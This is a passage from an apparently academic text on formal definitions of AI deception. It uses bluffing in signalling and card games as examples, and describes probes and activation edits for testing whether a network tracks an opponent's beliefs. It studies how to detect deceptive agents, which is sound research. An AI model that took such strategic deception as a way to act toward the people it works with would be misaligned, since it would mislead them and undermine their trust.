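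Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, set out the related definitions of belief and deception:

- An agent *believes* a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the statement is false.
- A player *deceives* another about a statement if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the statement, and the deceiver does not believe it.

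They illustrate this with a game that closely resembles a bluff. A signaller is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It can defend or retreat. Another player sees this choice and decides whether to attack, which benefits the attacker only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the other player attacks only if the signaller retreats.

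When the signaller is weak, all three parts of the definition hold. First, the other player has a false belief, because it holds back as it would if it had seen a strong signaller, and it would have attacked if it had seen a weak one. Second, the signaller defends in order to prevent an attack. Defending earns it 2 points and retreating would earn only 1, but retreating would earn 3 if no attack were coming either way. Third, the signaller does not believe that it is strong.

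The card game gives the same result if Aces are more common. Suppose the agent receives an Ace three times out of four and always bets. A call would win 2 chips a quarter of the time and lose 1 the rest of the time, for an average loss of a quarter of a chip, so the opponent always folds. These strategies form an equilibrium. When the agent holds a Queen, the opponent folds as it would if it had seen an Ace, but it would have called if it had seen the Queen, so it falsely believes that the agent holds an Ace. The agent wins 1 chip by betting and would win nothing by checking, but checking would be just as good if the opponent were certain to give up the pot anyway, so the agent intends the fold. The agent does not believe that it holds an Ace, because it would act the same way with a Queen. Its bluff is therefore deception under these definitions, even though a program could follow the strategy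 "always bet" without looking at its own card or considering the opponent's beliefs.

With equal numbers of Aces and Queens, the answer is less clear. Both players then choose at random, which Ward and colleagues model by giving a player a private random number that determines its action. When the opponent's number makes it fold, it counts as believing that the agent holds an Ace, but when the number makes it call, it does not. This is a strange use of "believe", since the opponent's estimate of the odds is the same in both cases.

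The agent's intention is also in doubt. In that equilibrium, checking a Queen already earns exactly as much as betting it, without any guarantee, so the bluff does not count as intended. But if the opponent calls only 40% of the time, a bluff earns 0.2 chips more than a check, and the definition applies again to the hands where the opponent folds. Whether a bluff is deceptive would then depend on a small difference in the opponent's calling rate, which seems a weakness of the definition.

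The definitions also leave room for dispute about what has the intention. Ward and colleagues' behavioral definition depends on how the agent would adapt. If the fold were guaranteed, a finished table of probabilities would not change its play, but the program together with its training would, because it would no longer lose anything by checking. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which adopts Ward and colleagues' account, assesses intent at the level of the design. Sahbane and colleagues' check for deception goes through every possible deal of the game and applies the definitions to the players' policies and payoffs, without examining what the signaller represents.

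These definitions also differ from the ordinary idea of deceiving somebody, because the deceiver need not have caused the false belief. If the dealer secretly swaps an Ace for a Queen and the agent then bets, the dealer caused the opponent's mistake, but the agent exploits it and so meets the definition. An agent that bets a Queen the opponent has seen deceives nobody, because the opponent has no false belief. An agent that ignores looks can therefore bluff deceptively on one hand and waste a chip on the next while following the same rule. We can conclude from its flat bluff rate that it does not respond to what opponents have seen, but not that it is honest.

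### Looking inside the network

Programs offer evidence that is hard to get from chimpanzees. As Aru and Vicente (2018) note in *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?*, researchers can change single components of an artificial system and see what happens. They can also train a probe on the system's internal activity to predict, for instance, which card the opponent expects.

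The probe's training data should include hands where the opponent is misinformed about the agent's card. If the opponent has always seen the agent's actual card, "the opponent expects an Ace" and "the agent holds an Ace" are true on exactly the same hands, and the probe might learn either. When the opponent expects an Ace but the agent holds a Queen, a probe for the opponent's expectation should report an Ace.

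An accurate probe shows that the network contains information about what the opponent saw, but not that it uses this information to choose its bets. A network could copy the whole record of the hand into its memory but choose its bet from its own card alone. A probe could then read off exactly what the opponent saw, even though the network would still bet half of its Queens in every condition. An untrained network with random weights is a useful comparison because it may also preserve enough of its input for a probe to succeed. If probes do as well on it, training did not create what they found in the trained network.

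Editing the activity tests whether the network uses the information. The experimenter runs one hand in which the opponent saw a Queen and another in which it saw an Ace, with the agent holding a Queen in both. The experimenter then takes the part of the activity that the probe reads and copies it from the second hand into the first. If the network uses this information, its probability of betting should rise from about 0 towards 1. Sobotka and colleagues' edits to a language model had little effect of this kind. An edit can fail even when the network uses the information, for example because the network stores it in several places and the experimenter changed only one.

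Editing the network's activity can also help with Penn and Povinelli's objection. A rise in betting would show that the network uses what the opponent saw, but a rule about cues could produce the same result. The experimenter could then copy activity from a hand where the opponent deduced the agent's card from the leftover card into a hand where the opponent has learned nothing. If this stops the network from bluffing, and the same part of the activity has the same effect when copied from a hand where the opponent simply saw the agent's card, then different cues feed into one internal variable. This would be fairly direct evidence for the kind of intervening variable that Whiten proposed. In animals, researchers can only infer such a variable from behavior.

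### Reading the four conditions together

Measured rates will seldom be exactly 0, 1/2 or 1, so the experimenter should match a result to a pattern only if the data rule out the other patterns. An agent can also track beliefs even if its no-look rate differs from one half. For example, an agent that expects opponents to call too often should never bluff on ordinary hands, but it should still bet against an opponent who thinks the agent has an Ace.

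| No look | Seen Queen | Misinformed opponent | Witnessed exchange | Conclusion it allows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | What the opponent saw did not affect bluffing | Whether the news arrived and was familiar; whether the agent represents it without using it; whether its bluffs are deceptive |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The agent responds to looks | Whether it represents anything beyond the look; "never bluff after a look" is enough |
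| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4, and also after a look at a spare card | The agent reacts to an interruption | Everything about beliefs |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | The agent treats an opponent as uninformed after any exchange | Whether it could use a false belief in another task |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The agent uses which card the opponent saw | Why it ignores the opponent's having watched the exchange |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | Bluffing follows what the opponent has reason to believe | If these conditions were in training, whether the agent memorized them; if not, whether its rules extend to new cues |
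| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | The same, for an agent that expects frequent calls | The same, and whether its opponents in training did call often |
| 1/2 | Differs between training runs | Differs between training runs | Differs between training runs | The inputs are probably unfamiliar | Everything about beliefs, until the experimenter retrains the agent |
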